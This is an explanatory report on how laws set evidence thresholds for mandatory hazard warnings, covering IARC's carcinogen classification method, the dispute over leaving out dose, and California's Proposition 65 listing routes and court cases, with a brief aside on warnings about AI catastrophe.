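# Evidentiary thresholds for mandatory hazard warnings under scientific uncertainty

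## What a warning threshold is and the steps that lead to a warning

A mandatory hazard warning is a statement about a danger that the law requires a seller or operator to give, such as the health notice on a cigarette packet or the flame symbol on a can of solvent. Every such law must set an evidentiary threshold, which is the amount and kind of evidence of harm needed before the duty to warn begins. A high threshold might require studies of people to establish that a substance causes disease, while a low one might require only that the substance has caused tumours in mice. Existing laws include both high and low thresholds, sometimes for the same chemical.

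Much of the argument about these laws concerns the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm under some conditions, whatever the exposure. A risk is the probability and size of the harm at people's actual exposures. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives an example in which a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with one is a risk. If everyone stays on the beach, the shark is still a hazard but poses no risk. A law can require a warning based on either hazard or risk, and the choice matters a good deal for products such as a shampoo that contains a trace of some chemical.

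Three institutions have strongly influenced how the law treats such chemicals. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, dates from 1965. In 1971 it took on the task of publishing monographs in which panels of scientists judge whether an agent can cause cancer. IARC (2019) says the series is meant to identify hazards, which it regards as the first step in cancer prevention, and it leaves regulation to governments.

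California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires the state to publish a list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm and requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to one. *Proposition 65 in Plain Language*, a guide from the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), says the law is meant to let Californians make informed decisions about protecting themselves from these chemicals. The list held about 900 chemicals in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Proposition 65* (2026).

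The European Union's Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation, in force since 20 January 2009, brought a United Nations system of standard hazard symbols and phrases into EU law. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says in *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* that the regulation aims to ensure a high level of protection for health and the environment and the free movement of goods.

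Wherever a law sets its threshold, some warnings will prove mistaken and others will come too late. A false alarm is a warning about a hazard that turns out not to be real. The usual example is saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration tried to ban it because it had caused cancer in rats, but the public protested the loss of diet drinks, Congress blocked the ban, and products carried a warning label instead (Los Angeles Times, *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*). In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, a federal body, removed saccharin from its own list of carcinogens. Later that year President Clinton signed a law that ended the labels after more than twenty years, according to the public radio station KUNC (2010).

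Even this example is contested. Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, called the removal a serious mistake in the group's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, citing tumours in several organs of test animals. The program's own board of advisers had also voted 4–3 in 1997 to keep saccharin on the list. Kenneth Olden, who directed the federal institute behind the removal, thought the original listing had been prudent given the evidence at the time. A false alarm does not necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake, because a threshold low enough to catch real hazards early will also catch some harmless substances.

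A missed hazard is a real hazard that nobody warned about in time. IARC notes that many early discoveries of cancer hazards at work came from workers and their doctors, who noticed how many people in one occupation were getting cancer. Because a cancer can take more than twenty years to appear after the first exposure, a law that requires human cases before a warning will often produce that warning too late for a whole generation of exposed people.

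### What the studies can show

Different people make the decisions that lead from scientific research to a warning. Scientists produce a body of studies. An expert body grades the evidence, and this grade is called a classification. An agency or a statute then adds the substance to a list of those that carry a duty to warn, a step known as listing. The law exempts exposures too small to matter and sets the wording of the warning. A court may review the result if somebody sues. Problems can begin at the first step, because an expert body cannot classify a substance that nobody has studied. IARC observes that long-term animal tests and studies of human cancer may exist for only a fraction of the agents that people now encounter.

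For chemicals, the evidence comes from studies of people, experiments on animals, and research into biological mechanisms. Most studies of people either follow a group for years and record who falls ill (a cohort study) or compare the past exposures of patients with those of healthy people (a case–control study). Researchers do not decide who is exposed in either type of study. People who are exposed tend to differ from others in other ways, and one of these differences may be the real cause of the disease, a problem called confounding.

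In 1991 IARC classified coffee as possibly carcinogenic, based on limited evidence that it caused bladder cancer. In 2016 a new panel considered nearly 500 relevant studies of people, withdrew that classification and found coffee "not classifiable". IARC explained in its *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018) that many of the early studies had not adequately accounted for smoking, which is a major cause of bladder cancer and often goes together with coffee drinking.

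Smoking alone can produce an association between coffee and bladder cancer. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 coffee drinkers smoke, compared with 200 of 1,000 people who never drink coffee. Suppose also that 3 in 100 smokers and 1 in 100 non-smokers get bladder cancer, and that coffee has no effect. The coffee drinkers will then have 20 cases (15 among smokers and 5 among non-smokers), and the others will have 14 (6 and 8). A researcher who ignores smoking will find over 40 per cent more bladder cancer among the coffee drinkers. The difference disappears if she compares smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers. But she can correct only for factors she has thought of and measured, so a credible association in people may not establish a cause.

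Animal experiments largely remove this problem, because the experimenter can choose at random which animals receive the substance. But a test on a few hundred rats has no realistic chance of revealing a danger that strikes one animal in 100,000, so experimenters give large doses, which produce enough tumours to count if the substance causes them. Someone must then infer what a small dose would do. The risk may shrink in proportion to the dose, so that a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, or there may be a dose below which there is no risk, if the body can clear or repair the effects of small amounts. High-dose results alone cannot show which is true, and IARC's panels do not attempt such extrapolation.

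In the saccharin experiments, the sweetener made up at least 3% of the rats' diet, according to *Saccharin's mostly sweet following* (Los Angeles Times, 2010). A person who eats 1.5 kilograms of food a day would have to eat 45 grams of pure saccharin daily to reach 3%. According to OEHHA, IARC re-evaluated saccharin in 1999 and concluded that the rats' bladder tumours arose through a mechanism that is not relevant to humans, because rat and human urine differ in critical ways.

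Rat studies still provide some evidence about cancer risk in humans. Most known human carcinogens that scientists have tested adequately in animals have caused cancer in at least one species, and for some agents the animal result came before the human one. IARC therefore treats a substance with sufficient evidence in animals as a potential hazard to people unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The record of known human carcinogens does not, however, establish that most substances that cause cancer in animals also cause it in humans.

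Mechanistic research examines how a substance could cause a tumour. Scientists look for properties that known carcinogens tend to share, such as damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system, in exposed people, animals or cells in a dish. This evidence can appear long before a cancer does, which makes it especially useful for early warnings. It can also be evidence against a hazard, as it was for saccharin. However, a plausible mechanism does not establish that a substance causes cancer. Oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, is on IARC's list of suspicious properties, but substances that do not cause cancer can also induce it. Cells in a dish may also process a chemical differently from a whole body.

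### From the studies to the label

In classification, experts turn this mixed material into a grade. At IARC, a working group of specialists without conflicts of interest meets for about eight days and tries to reach consensus. Experts with conflicts of interest may contribute knowledge but take no part in the evaluation. Under CLP, by contrast, manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain must classify most substances themselves, according to the European Commission, and the EU sets a common classification only in certain cases. Companies therefore make the first judgement on most substances, though they would often prefer a label with fewer warnings.

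Readers can misunderstand even a careful classification. IARC's "probably carcinogenic" denotes stronger evidence than "possibly carcinogenic", but neither term stands for a probability. The grade also does not measure potency, so tobacco smoking's place in IARC's top group does not indicate how much danger each cigarette adds. "Not classifiable" often means that the research has large gaps, but people easily take it to mean safe.

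Listing gives the grade legal force. OEHHA keeps California's Proposition 65 list, but the law requires it to list some chemicals on the basis of an IARC classification alone. IARC declines to recommend regulation, but its classification can trigger a legal duty. The list can also lag behind IARC's classifications. Saccharin was added in October 1989, after a court decision had enforced this rule. IARC changed its classification of saccharin in 1999, but OEHHA did not remove it from the list until April 2001 (*Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001*, 2001).

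Proposition 65 starts from hazard, but its exemption for small exposures takes risk into account. OEHHA sets safe harbor levels, which are exposure levels below which a business need not warn. It has not set one for every listed chemical, and where none exists the business must warn or show that the exposure poses no significant risk. A business may also warn on the assumption that a listed chemical is present, without measuring anything. OEHHA discourages unnecessary warnings, but the penalty for a missing one can reach $2,500 per violation per day, which gives businesses a reason to warn anyway. Steptoe, a law firm critical of the statute, says that many companies warn purely to avoid lawsuits and that Californians now see so many warnings that the warnings have lost their effect. A notice about a real carcinogen in a harmless amount is not a false alarm as defined above, but a shopper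 who reads it cannot tell it from one.

A warning's wording affects what shoppers believe. Legislators and agencies usually prescribe or suggest the text, and the seller puts it on the product. CLP labels combine red-bordered pictograms with signal words and set phrases about the hazard. Critics of Proposition 65 notices usually complain that consumers mistake a statement about hazard for one about risk. Steptoe argues that a reasonable person may conclude that a product will cause cancer when it contains a minute and essentially harmless amount of the chemical. But a text with enough qualifications to satisfy every scientist may fail to alarm people who should be alarmed.

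Finally, a court may have to decide whether the state can require the warning at all. In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel private speech, and sellers have used it successfully to challenge warnings based on disputed science. OEHHA listed diethanolamine, an ingredient in shampoos and lotions, in June 2012 after IARC had found it possibly carcinogenic. In June 2026 a federal court barred California's Attorney General from enforcing the cancer warning for it in cosmetics. *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings For DEA In Cosmetics* (Mondaq, 2026) counts this as the fourth such order in recent years. The industry's trade association had argued that the listing rested on a single study in a strain of mice especially prone to cancer. The Attorney General agreed to the judgment without conceding the constitutional point, so the court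 did not have to resolve the dispute on its merits. The case therefore did not settle whether the warning had been required on too little evidence or the order ended a warning about a real hazard.

Federal law can also override a state's rules on the same matter, which is called preemption. The Supreme Court has ruled that federal law bars claims that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup failed to warn of cancer, as Law360 reported in *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. Preemption can therefore block a warning for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the science.

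### A harm that has not happened

Lawmakers designed these warning rules for harms that produce cases to study. The dispute over saccharin involved rats with bladder tumours, and the dispute over coffee involved patients who could be counted. A compulsory warning about AI catastrophe would have no such record to draw on, because no such catastrophe has occurred. The term covers mass death, comparable damage or loss of human control caused by AI systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. The duty to warn would presumably fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. A legislature could not sensibly wait for the first cases, as the law once waited for sick workers, because the first case might be the catastrophe itself. The question is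 what evidence, short of the event, should oblige a developer to warn, and who should judge that evidence.

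## Classifying a hazard: the IARC method and the dispute over leaving out dose

IARC's panels judge how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer. They do not judge how much of it a person would have to eat, breathe or touch, and many of IARC's critics object to that omission. The panels follow rules set out in the Preamble to the Monographs. The current version, the first revision in twelve years, took effect in January 2019 and still applies to new evaluations (IARC, 2019).

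### Choosing the agent, the panel and the studies

About every five years, IARC convenes an advisory group, which recommends agents to evaluate from those that scientists, governments and members of the public have nominated. An "agent" is anything IARC can evaluate, including viruses, radiation and occupations such as painting. IARC then chooses from these recommendations, considering public health priorities and how much research exists. Agents that nobody suspects of causing cancer rarely get this far, so the proportion of evaluated agents that turn out to be carcinogenic is a poor guide to the proportion among chemicals in general.

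The recent evaluation of three phthalates, chemicals that make PVC flooring and cables flexible, followed the usual course. An advisory group had given all three high priority for 2025–2029. According to IARC's *Director's Report* (2026), the agency announced the evaluation on 3 June 2025, and the panel met in Lyon a year later. IARC collects studies and recruits experts between the announcement and the meeting.

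Candidates for a panel must declare their financial interests, including fees for testifying in court, and any public positions they have taken on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the members' names with a summary of these interests, so that outsiders can point out omissions. IARC forbids anyone to lobby the members.

In its *IARC Preamble Comments* (2018), the American Chemistry Council, an industry trade association, asked IARC to consider qualified experts from all sectors for panel membership, subject to strict conflict rules. Panel members have usually published research on the agent under review, so some may end up judging their own work. IARC addresses this by having someone unconnected with a study lead the discussion of it. Excluding such members would be a stronger safeguard, but people who had never worked on an agent might miss faults in studies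 of it.

The panel considers only publicly available studies. Most are scientific articles, though government reports and doctoral theses may also qualify. A company's unpublished study counts only if the company discloses enough for the panel to check its quality and look for selective reporting. Regulators, by contrast, often rely on studies that manufacturers submit in confidence. IARC and regulators can therefore disagree about a pesticide partly because they have read different studies, as happened with the weedkiller glyphosate.

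### Grading each kind of evidence

Separate subgroups of the panel grade the studies of people, the animal experiments and the research into mechanisms. For studies of people, the top grade is sufficient evidence, meaning the panel has found a positive association and can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". Evidence is limited when a causal explanation is credible but the panel cannot rule out those alternatives. It is inadequate when the studies are too poor or inconsistent to support a conclusion, or when there are none.

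IARC does not define "reasonable confidence" numerically or set a minimum number of studies, though it expects that a single study in a single population will almost never be enough. Panel members consider whether the association is strong and consistent across studies, and whether the risk rises with exposure. They have no formula for weighing these points, so two competent panels could disagree about a borderline case.

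The requirements for the remaining grade, evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity, are much harder to meet. Several high-quality studies must cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no increase in risk. Because some cancers take decades to appear, IARC does not accept follow-up much shorter than about 30 years as evidence that an agent does not cause cancer. A product first sold in 2005 could not receive this grade until about 2035, however many people had used it.

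Animal studies usually provide sufficient evidence when malignant tumours increase in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-run study can be enough if the tumours increase in both sexes. A single experiment that does not meet these conditions counts as limited evidence, as does an increase in benign tumours alone.

Panels rate mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. Under the 2019 rules, they organise it around ten "key characteristics", IARC's term for properties that known carcinogens tend to share. When the evidence is strong, the panel must specify whether it comes from exposed people, human cells and tissues, or only other experimental systems. The panel may instead find strong evidence that the agent acts like a family of agents that includes known or probable carcinogens. It may also find strong evidence that the process that caused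 tumours in animals does not operate in humans.

### Combining the grades

The panel then combines its grades into an overall classification. The table below shows the Preamble's combinations and the number of agents in each group in IARC's online database on 23 July 2026.

| Group (number of agents) | Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic (135) | Sufficient | Any | Any |
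| 1 | Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans |
| 2A, probably carcinogenic (98) | Limited | Sufficient | Strong but not in exposed humans, limited, or inadequate |
| 2A | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues |
| 2A | Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system |
| 2A | Limited or inadequate | Any | Strong that the agent acts like known or probable carcinogens |
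| 2B, possibly carcinogenic (329) | Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate |
| 2B | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in experimental systems only, limited, or inadequate |
| 2B | Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, in any system |
| 2B | Limited | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
| 3, not classifiable (498) | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans |
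| 3 | All other combinations | | |

Manufacturers used the chemical PFOA for decades to make non-stick coatings. In 2023 the panel placed it in Group 1, although studies of people gave only limited evidence that it causes kidney and testicular cancer. The panel found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, and strong evidence from exposed people that PFOA alters gene regulation and suppresses the immune system. Under the second row of the table, that combination was enough to classify PFOA as "carcinogenic to humans".

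The panel put all three phthalates in a lower group, Group 2B. IARC (2026) reports that the panel found inadequate human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence for each. The animal evidence was sufficient for butyl benzyl phthalate and diisononyl phthalate but only limited for dibutyl phthalate. Strong mechanistic evidence is enough for Group 2B on its own, so all three qualified. For the two chemicals with sufficient animal evidence, the mechanistic evidence presumably came from experimental systems other than human cells, because strong evidence from human cells would have put them in Group 2A.

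IARC placed saccharin in Group 3 in 1999 because the mechanism by which it causes tumours in rats does not apply to people. It used older rules, but the current table would give the same result.

When the animal evidence is sufficient and the human evidence is inadequate, as it is for many industrial chemicals, the mechanistic evidence determines which of the four groups an agent goes into. It goes into Group 1 if there is strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people, Group 2A if the strong evidence comes from human cells, and Group 2B if the mechanistic evidence is weaker. It goes into Group 3 if there is strong evidence that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans.

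The panel may depart from the table in exceptional cases if it explains why. IARC uses "consensus" to mean broad agreement, not necessarily unanimity, and the chair may poll the members when it is unclear whether there is a consensus. The published volume may summarise a minority's reasoning, but IARC does not release the drafts.

IARC classified most of the agents in the database before 2019. At that time, a panel could use mechanistic and other data to move an agent up or down from the group that the human and animal studies suggested. In its list of classifications, IARC (2019) marks phenacetin, a former painkiller, as upgraded to Group 1 in this way and amitrole, a weedkiller, as downgraded to Group 3. Two agents in the same group may therefore have met somewhat different standards.

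Group 3 holds 47 per cent of the 1,060 agents. The 2019 revision dropped Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which contained only caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. A panel can now add a sentence to note that an agent has been well studied and has shown no evidence of carcinogenic activity.

### Strength of evidence and size of danger

Because the groups do not measure potency, Group 1 contains both processed meat and tobacco smoking. In 2015 an IARC panel found sufficient evidence that processed meat, such as bacon and ham, causes bowel cancer. It estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk by about 18 per cent. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as non-smokers, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

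Suppose that 40 in 1,000 people who eat no processed meat get bowel cancer at some point in their lives, which is close to the overall American rate. Among 1,000 people who eat 50 grams a day, about 47 will get it, or 7 more. Suppose also that 10 in 1,000 people who never smoke get lung cancer. At 15 times the risk, 150 in 1,000 smokers will get it, or 140 more, not counting the other diseases that smoking causes.

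When IARC announced the classification, it cited estimates that diets high in processed meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, compared with about a million for tobacco. A small risk to each person can cause many deaths when hundreds of millions of people eat the food. This is part of IARC's reason for identifying hazards even where the risk appears low. It argues that exposure may be widespread and that in many populations nobody has measured it.

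The groups also don't account for benefits. According to the IARC Director's report, a recent volume of the Monographs placed three medicines in Group 1: hydrochlorothiazide, which lowers blood pressure; voriconazole, an antifungal; and tacrolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. A transplant patient who stopped taking tacrolimus after reading the classification could lose the organ.

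### Aspartame

In July 2023, IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) published their conclusions on aspartame, a sweetener in many diet drinks, on the same day. IARC placed aspartame in Group 2B. JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk, at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

For an adult who weighs 70 kilograms, the limit is 40 × 70 = 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains roughly 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so this adult could drink 9 to 14 cans a day before exceeding the limit, if she got no aspartame from other food. For a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the limit is 800 milligrams a day, or about 3 to 4 cans.

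Harm also does not begin at the limit. JECFA set it in 1981 by dividing a dose that had not harmed rats, 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, by 100. For the 70-kilogram adult, the full rat dose would be 280 grams of aspartame a day, the amount in more than 900 cans.

IARC's panel had found limited evidence in people, in animals and in the research on mechanisms. A few studies had linked artificially sweetened drinks to liver cancer, but the panel could not rule out chance, bias or confounding. Confounding is a serious possibility because people often switch to diet drinks when they are overweight or have diabetes, and both conditions raise the risk of liver cancer.

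The two conclusions are mostly compatible, because IARC considered whether aspartame can cause cancer at all, while JECFA considered how much of it people can safely consume. But the two bodies also described the evidence differently. JECFA found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans unconvincing and noted that aspartame breaks down in the gut into substances that people also absorb from ordinary food. IARC graded the evidence "limited", which means that a causal link is credible. A law that required a cancer warning for everything in Group 2B would put one on every can of drink sweetened with aspartame, while a law that followed JECFA would not require any.

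### Whether a classification should include dose

In 2016, the toxicologist Alan Boobis and colleagues published the best-known attack on this approach, *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded and serve neither science nor society*. They traced the approach to a 1970s belief that chemicals divide into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Toxicologists have since found that some chemicals cause tumours only at doses high enough to injure tissue, and that carcinogens differ enormously in potency. They argued that a scheme that ignores these differences puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. They expected such schemes to cause needless health scares and the loss of useful products, and wanted assessors to consider hazard, dose and exposure together. They made the same complaint about the UN system that the EU has adopted for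 its chemical labels.

The objection is strongest where a classification rests on animal experiments. Those experiments use such large doses that a Group 2B classification based on them provides little information about the risk from the amounts in a shampoo or a vinyl floor. The objection is weaker where the human evidence is sufficient, because people in those studies developed cancer at real-world exposures, though many were workers with far more exposure than the average consumer.

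IARC can also reply that there is no single risk for it to report. A factory worker who handles phthalates every day has a different exposure from an office worker with a vinyl floor, and a global agency cannot calculate a figure that applies to both. A national regulator with local data can use IARC's finding to work out the risk, but it may take years to do so or never do it, and until then the public has only the phrase "possibly carcinogenic". IARC holds that finding a hazard should lead to some protective action, either after a risk assessment or directly, in which case no one has to consider the dose.

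The epidemiologist Neil Pearce and more than a hundred co-authors had defended IARC a year earlier, in *IARC Monographs* (2015). They examined claims that its panels overlooked weak studies and had biased members, and found the claims unconvincing. They argued that disagreement by individual scientists with some evaluations is not evidence that the process has failed. This is a reasonable defence of how panels grade evidence, but it does not answer Boobis and colleagues, whose complaint would stand even if every panel graded the evidence perfectly.

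In 2019, IARC revised its rules in ways that partly met some of its critics' requests. According to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), the evidence on carcinogens and the methods for assessing it had changed significantly. The American Chemistry Council had asked for formal systematic reviews, and the new rules apply the principles of systematic review to all the evidence on cancer. They also require panels to examine critically how the key human studies measured exposure. In IARC's *Preamble Public Comments* (2018), one contributor had urged the agency to explain the difference between hazard and risk, and pointed to the word "risks" in the title of the series. IARC changed the title to refer to "hazards".

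The method still leaves out dose, however. A panel can discount tumours in rats if the mechanism does not operate in humans, but the table has no row for a mechanism that operates in humans only at high doses. The panel therefore treats a chemical with such a mechanism the same as one that might be dangerous in any amount.

### The EPA's descriptors

Under its 2005 guidelines for assessing carcinogens, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may give one chemical different descriptors for different doses or routes into the body. The guidelines provide five standard descriptors: "carcinogenic to humans", "likely to be carcinogenic to humans", "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential", "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential" and "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Assessors choose a descriptor by weighing all the evidence together, rather than from a table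 of combinations, and explain their conclusion in a written narrative.

Chloroform, for example, forms in small amounts when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. Large doses kill cells in the liver and kidneys of laboratory animals, and tumours can develop as the tissue repeatedly regrows. In 2001 EPA concluded that chloroform is likely to be carcinogenic to humans at exposures high enough to cause this damage, and not likely to be at lower exposures. IARC's classification of chloroform, Group 2B, does not mention dose, so it is less useful than EPA's to someone deciding whether to drink tap water.

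EPA could reach that conclusion only because toxicologists understood how chloroform causes tumours. For many chemicals they do not, and EPA then assumes by default that the risk falls in proportion to the dose but never reaches zero. The split descriptor would also be awkward to use in a warning law. If a statute required a warning for every chemical that EPA considers "likely to be carcinogenic", its drafters would have to say which half of the chloroform conclusion applied, and a seller would have to know how much chloroform each customer would absorb. An IARC group is cruder, but a seller can look it up without estimating anyone's exposure.

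### Pressure on IARC since 2025

On 8 June 2026, the day before the phthalates panel opened, the US Department of Health and Human Services published the *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*, in which officials took up the argument about dose. They accused IARC of often blurring "the line between hazard and true risk" and of advancing politicised narratives. They said American institutions should make American regulatory decisions, using practical data on exposure.

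Their main example, that IARC equates red meat with tobacco, was inaccurate. IARC puts red meat in Group 2A, a step below tobacco, and processed meat in Group 1 with smoking. The charge that IARC blurs hazard and risk is also hard to reconcile with the Preamble, in which IARC calls the distinction fundamental. The charge is fairer as a criticism of the group names, since IARC chose to call some agents "probably carcinogenic" although the term does not stand for a probability.

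The statement announced no funding cut, but American support for IARC seems to be shrinking. The United States formally left the World Health Organization in January 2026, according to Novinite's *US Cuts Ties with WHO, Citing 'Bloated Bureaucracy' and Pandemic Failures*. In March, the website that published Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026) carried a report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was cutting ties with IARC without announcing it. IARC's database lists grants for the Monographs from two NIH institutes, one dating from 1982 and the other from 1992, and gives 2026 as the final year of both. These dates are consistent with the report, although grants can end for other reasons.

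IARC could lose evidence as well as money. IARC (2026) mentions research on PFOA and kidney cancer, which the same two institutes funded, among the American projects that feed into its evaluations. According to the IARC newsletter, studies of exposed people were the key evidence for most of the 24 agents added to Group 1 since IARC re-evaluated the whole group in 2008–2009. If fewer such studies reach the panels, more agents are likely to remain in Groups 2B and 3 because nobody has gathered the evidence that would move them.

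The Director's report acknowledges growing financial pressure and calls continued funding of the Monographs essential. In 2025 and 2026, IARC and the World Health Organization also updated their procedure for coordinating and communicating about evaluations. The rules for grading evidence have not changed, and the programme continues. A panel on cannabis smoking is due to meet in November 2026, and one on lead and cadmium in October 2027.

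## From classification to compulsory warning: Proposition 65

IARC leaves governments to decide what to do about a carcinogen. California's voters made much of that decision in advance by approving Proposition 65, which requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people whom they knowingly and intentionally expose to a listed chemical. The duty begins 12 months after the chemical is listed.

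### The four routes to the list

California's Labor Code defines hazardous workplace substances to include anything IARC has identified as causing cancer in people or laboratory animals. Proposition 65 requires the state to list at least those substances, so OEHHA has almost no discretion over them. According to OEHHA's *How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, the public may comment before any listing. But a state regulation prevents OEHHA from considering comments on IARC's science, as Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, pointed out in a lawsuit against the agency. A company can argue that OEHHA has misread an IARC classification, but not that IARC got the science wrong.

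The state has the most discretion when it uses its own experts. According to OEHHA's *State's Qualified Experts*, the Governor appoints two committees of scientists, one for cancer and one for reproductive harm, and OEHHA's staff compile the evidence for them. A committee can list a chemical if its members think valid scientific testing has "clearly shown" that the chemical causes the relevant harm. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2018 California Code* (2018), does not specify how many studies are needed or in which species.

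The committees have also designated five "authoritative bodies" whose formal findings can put a chemical on the list: IARC, the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. OEHHA's *Listing via the Authoritative Bodies (AB) Mechanism* (2025) shows that the agency must first check the body's report against criteria in state regulations, then allow 30 days for comments. OEHHA must judge what the body found, but it does not re-evaluate the underlying studies from scratch.

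Finally, the state lists a chemical if a state or federal agency formally requires someone to label or identify it as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Most chemicals listed this way are prescription drugs that already carry such a warning because the Food and Drug Administration requires it. OEHHA has little evidence to evaluate in these cases, because the other agency has already decided that the evidence justifies a warning.

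A 2020 ruling on the plastics chemical BPA, published by Justia, confirmed that the four routes are independent, so a chemical that fails to qualify by one can still qualify by another.

### What "known to the state" means

Proposition 65 warnings describe a chemical as "known to the State of California" to cause cancer. In 1986, supporters of the measure told voters that it covered chemicals "scientifically known—not merely suspected, but known" to cause cancer and birth defects. The first list, in February 1987, contained only 26 carcinogens and three chemicals that harm reproduction, according to the California Court of Appeal in *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard* (2012). The Governor had left out chemicals known to cause harm only in animals and referred them to a panel for further study. A citizens' group sued, and in 1989 the same court ordered him to include them.

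In the 1989 case, both sides agreed to treat IARC's term "sufficient evidence" as equivalent to "known". A chemical can therefore be "known to the state" to cause cancer because it causes tumours in mice, even if nobody has established that it causes cancer in people. The law firm Steptoe objects that listings based only on animal data do not justify warnings to humans. The court rejected that argument in 1989 because the statute refers expressly to animal carcinogens. That settles the legal question, but a shopper who reads "known to cause cancer" will probably assume it means cancer in people.

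The 1989 decision left open what to do about weaker evidence. In June 2009, OEHHA proposed to list vinyl acetate and styrene, which manufacturers use to make polystyrene. IARC had placed both chemicals in Group 2B. It had found limited evidence that styrene causes cancer in people and in animals. For vinyl acetate, it had found limited evidence in animals and inadequate evidence in people. A trade association representing about 95 per cent of the North American styrene industry sued to stop the listing, and the world's leading producer of vinyl acetate joined the case.

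OEHHA argued that, read literally, the law required it to list every chemical in Group 2B. The Labor Code refers to a federal rule on workplace hazards, and that rule treats IARC's monographs as establishing that a chemical is "a carcinogen or potential carcinogen". The court replied that the federal rule also covers hazards that have nothing to do with cancer or reproduction, so a literal reading would put those on the list too, which even OEHHA did not want. It relied instead on the promise to voters that the law would exclude chemicals that were "only suspect". The court also declined to defer to OEHHA, which had not used the Labor Code route for IARC listings during most of the law's first 15 years. The judges thought OEHHA might know better than a court whether a chemical causes cancer, but had no special insight into whether the statute requires a known cause or a possible one.

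Since that ruling, a Group 2B classification by IARC has not been enough for OEHHA to list a chemical unless there is also sufficient evidence in humans or animals. By this test, IARC's 2026 finding on butyl benzyl phthalate would qualify because the animal evidence was sufficient, but its findings on dibutyl phthalate and aspartame would not, although they are also in Group 2B. The same reasoning could also exclude some agents in Group 2A. IARC can now place an agent there with limited human evidence, less than sufficient animal evidence and strong mechanistic evidence, and it is doubtful whether such an agent is "known" to cause cancer in the court's sense.

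The ruling did not establish that either chemical was safe. OEHHA listed vinyl acetate in early 2025, and the duty to warn about it began on 3 January 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026).

In the dispute over glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, OEHHA had to list a chemical as a known carcinogen because of an IARC finding that contradicted the agency's own earlier assessment. IARC placed glyphosate in Group 2A in 2015 and found the animal evidence sufficient, so the styrene ruling did not help Monsanto. That September, OEHHA announced that it would list the chemical. As Monsanto's complaint pointed out, OEHHA had earlier assessed glyphosate for drinking water and judged it "unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans".

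Monsanto argued that California could not constitutionally hand this decision to IARC. A state appeal court rejected all four of the company's arguments in April 2018, according to Justia's summary of *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment*. The court held that IARC was not the kind of private corporation that the state constitution forbids an initiative to empower. It also held that relying on IARC was not an unlawful delegation of authority and did not violate the company's right to due process or the federal guarantee of republican government. According to a machine-made summary by the legal database Midpage, the court reasoned that the delegation was lawful because the voters had already settled the basic policy and left IARC only to find facts. The exemption for small exposures was among the safeguards that made the delegation acceptable.

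The court also considered that voters wanted some substances listed automatically because they believed state agencies had failed to protect them, according to National Law Review's *California Court Upholds Labor Code Listing Mechanism in Monsanto Glyphosate Case* (2018). The Governor's short first list suggests that voters had reason to worry about official discretion. Under an automatic rule, however, the state must act on IARC's conclusion even when its own scientists disagree. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in August 2018, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Monsanto Co. v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018). Glyphosate has been on the list since July 2017, although a federal court found in early 2018 that the warning would be misleading.

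### How much exposure requires a warning

For a listed carcinogen, the law exempts exposures that pose no significant risk even if they continue for a lifetime. State regulations define this as at most one extra cancer case per 100,000 exposed people. OEHHA calculates the corresponding daily amount for individual chemicals, called the no-significant-risk level, which is the safe harbor level for a carcinogen.

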